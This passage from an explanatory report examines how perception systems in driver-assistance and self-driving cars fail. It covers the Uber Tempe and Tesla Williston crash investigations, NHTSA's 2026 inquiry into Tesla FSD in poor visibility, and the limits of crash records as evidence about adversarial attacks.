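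Emergency braking and the driver can still prevent harm after the car has made a mistake. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) criticises earlier research for largely ignoring both, and describes a simulator that includes emergency braking and a model of driver reactions. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) reports that an attack on adaptive cruise control caused hazards 142.9 times as often as simpler attacks. The ratio may be this large only because the simpler attacks almost never worked. The paper also stresses that drivers and basic safety functions can prevent harm from attacks.

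Automatic braking systems can stop a car that is about to hit something, but they don't activate when an error makes it drive at the wrong speed on an empty road. A false detection may also trigger the braking.

### What outsiders cannot check

Wang and colleagues could not determine why C2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. They suggest that its makers may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, been slow to adopt newer network designs, or set different standards for different signs. Each explanation would require a different fix. The display shows only whether the car accepted the sign, so an attack that nearly worked looks the same as one that had no effect.

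For the same reason, nobody outside the companies can say what happens if an attack makes a car mistake one sign for another. Wang and colleagues did not test this kind of attack on cars. Its success would depend on whether the car replaces an earlier reading of a sign with a later one. If it does, a correct reading just before the car passes a speed-limit sign would undo the error. Otherwise, the car would keep its first reading.

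The researchers informed all four manufacturers of the results and agreed with them to keep the models anonymous. An owner of one of the five candidate models therefore cannot find out whether it was C2, or whether a software update has since corrected the fault. Tencent Keen Security Lab could see much more in 2018 because it had broken into a Tesla's computer and could read the network's scores directly. Tesla then closed the security hole, which made its cars safer from intruders but also ended that method of inspection.

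## Crash investigations and field reports

Outsiders who test a production car usually see only its display, but investigators can often obtain its internal records after a serious crash. Two US federal agencies investigate such crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and determines their probable causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and looks for defects across whole model lines.

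### A pedestrian classified as a vehicle and a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. It combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path.

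The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the system recorded about the woman the vehicle struck.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
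| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The system detected her early enough, but it kept losing track of her movement. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its category. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever the category changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object that had not yet moved. When the category stayed the same long enough to build up some history, the system still predicted that she would travel along the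 left lane instead of across it.

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.6-metre lane in about 2.6 seconds, so one second of remembered positions would have shown her moving sideways by more than a metre. The car was about 48 metres away from her 2.5 seconds before impact. If the system had predicted her path correctly then, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding its designers' limits for automatic braking, according to a rough calculation that ignores processing delays. The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away.

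The system never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, there was no crosswalk and the design made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. The investigators describe this as a feature of the design, not something a network had learned from its training images, though it resembles a classifier relying on the background. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

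The Tempe crash is weak evidence about image classifiers specifically, because the classifications in the timeline came from radar and lidar. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

An attentive person would probably have done better. Four days later, police placed an officer in similar dark clothing, with a bicycle, at the same spot in the same lighting. A colleague driving the car at 5 mph could see the officer from 637 feet away, a distance that takes more than nine seconds to cover at 45 mph. The driver knew someone would be there, which made the task easier than ordinary driving. People may also be unsure at first whether a distant shape is a cyclist or a pedestrian, but they remember which way it was moving when they change their minds.

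### What else failed in Tempe

Several of the failures had nothing to do with perception. When the system detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when that second began. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Nassi and colleagues inferred the opposite preference for the Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian.

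After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Removing the delay alone would have helped little, because the system also limited how quickly braking force could build up. Within that limit, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have left the car going about 35 mph when it hit her.

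Volvo's own emergency braking had no such restriction, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it does not show that Volvo's camera would have recognised her in the dark.

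The operator was looking down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes and to brake as hard as allowed even if a collision is unavoidable. The company, which already knew the details of the crash, estimated that the new version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

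### A trailer seen from the side

The Tempe crash provides little evidence about cameras, but a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 is more clearly connected to image recognition. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit the side of a trailer on a clear day as the truck turned left across the car's path. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the car's speed as 74 mph and states that neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated.

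The car braked automatically only if both its camera and radar detected a threat. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the Mobileye chip that processed the camera images relied on a large collection of pictures of vehicles from behind, in which the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar did not help either, because it was designed for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car.

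This looks like a failure on an out-of-distribution image. A person would be unlikely to make the same mistake, because drivers recognise a trailer from the side and know that it blocks the road. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, during which a car at 74 mph travels about 230 metres. The agency based its explanation on the system's design, not on a record of the camera software's output during those seconds, so the mechanism is likely but unconfirmed.

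In an earlier industry project, test cars usually recognised crossing vehicles very late or not at all, partly because the vehicles were in view so briefly. The engineers also had trouble making the cars brake for crossing traffic without causing more false alarms. When NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, none said its emergency braking was designed for such collisions. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path.

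NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, because the crash was outside what the system was built to handle. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and criticised a design that let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods. A vision system can therefore fail to recognise a large object in plain view without investigators classing the failure as a defect or the probable cause.

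The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another partly automated Tesla hit a semitrailer at an intersection and one person died. The car was a 2018 model, built after Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras, so the explanation for the Williston crash does not automatically apply.

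### Glare, fog and dust

The largest current inquiry concerns cars that rely on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance systems in mid-2021. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that drives the car while the driver supervises, after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

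On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall but is not a finding of a defect. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). By then the agency had identified nine crashes, and the number of deaths remained at one.

Tesla's software is supposed to detect when its cameras see poorly, as in fog, and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this safeguard, which NHTSA suspects often fails. In the crashes reviewed for NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system did not recognise the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

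These crashes could have different causes. Glare may have removed the vehicle from the image, so that neither a classifier nor a person looking at the same picture could find it. Or the vehicle may have been faintly visible but unlike anything in the training images. NHTSA's public summary does not distinguish between these possibilities. A driver blinded by the sun tends to notice and can slow down, and the inquiry is mainly about whether the software can do the same.

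Tesla started work on an update to its visibility check on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company announced a new way of processing the camera signal, which it said eliminates the effect of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the change or which cars had it.

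In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many of its training images show such conditions. It also asked how often the visibility check is right or wrong, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking. Finally, it asked about a 2024 update that changed one visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

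The letter also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. The letter does not describe the document's contents. The agency also asks whether Tesla intends to file a recall for each change to the system and, if not, why. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the inquiry as still under way.

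An early report of a crash can leave its cause unknown. In Fairfield, California, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, let alone that it had failed to recognise the patrol car.

### Lookalikes and deliberate deception

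The word "bicycle" in the Tempe timeline had some basis, since there was a bicycle in front of the car, but the software mistakenly treated a woman pushing it as a cyclist riding along the lane. The records in this case support a fairly confident account of the mechanism because they include both the category and the path that the software predicted from it.

A stop sign pictured on a billboard causes a different kind of error, because the picture contains almost everything that identifies a real sign. Only its flatness, size and surroundings show that it does not apply to traffic. When a Tesla stopped for such a picture in tests by Nassi and colleagues, the cause was clear because the researchers controlled what the billboard displayed. But an unexplained stop near a billboard in ordinary traffic could also result from a shadow or an error in the car's map.

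In the official findings discussed here, investigators never cited a deliberately altered sign, road marking or object as a cause. The attacks on production cars by McAfee, Tencent Keen Security Lab and others were all researchers' own tests. Uber did record two hostile acts, in each of which a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. They were among 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash.

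Crash reports could miss a physical adversarial example. Stickers on a sign look like ordinary vandalism, and a projected image disappears when someone switches off the projector. In most tests on production cars, a successful attack only changed the dashboard display, which would rarely lead to an investigation. The absence of attacks from these findings is therefore some evidence that they are not a common cause of serious crashes, but it is very weak evidence of how often anyone has tried one.

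### How far crash records can be trusted

Investigators see only the errors that ended in a crash and came to their attention. If attentive drivers corrected 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, nine crashes would correspond to about 900 errors. Companies also have to find the crashes in their own data. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

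The public sees less of the crash evidence than investigators do. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe cases found in federal filings and question how much anyone can learn from redacted records. A report that a system was engaged does not show that the system caused the crash or misread an image.

Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate without the distance driven. Nine crashes in 10 million miles of glare and fog would be one per 1.1 million miles, while nine in a billion would be one per 111 million. The NTSB listed missing exposure data as a safety issue in 2017. In 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but did not ask for a separate count of miles driven in poor visibility.

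A comparison with people needs the same figures for human drivers. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB reported 36,560 deaths on American roads in 2018 and linked the large majority to human error, including impaired, distracted and tired driving. That total does not show how often people crash because glare or darkness hid something from them. The crashes in Tempe and Williston do not provide a clean comparison either, because in both a person was supposed to be watching the road and also failed to react in time.
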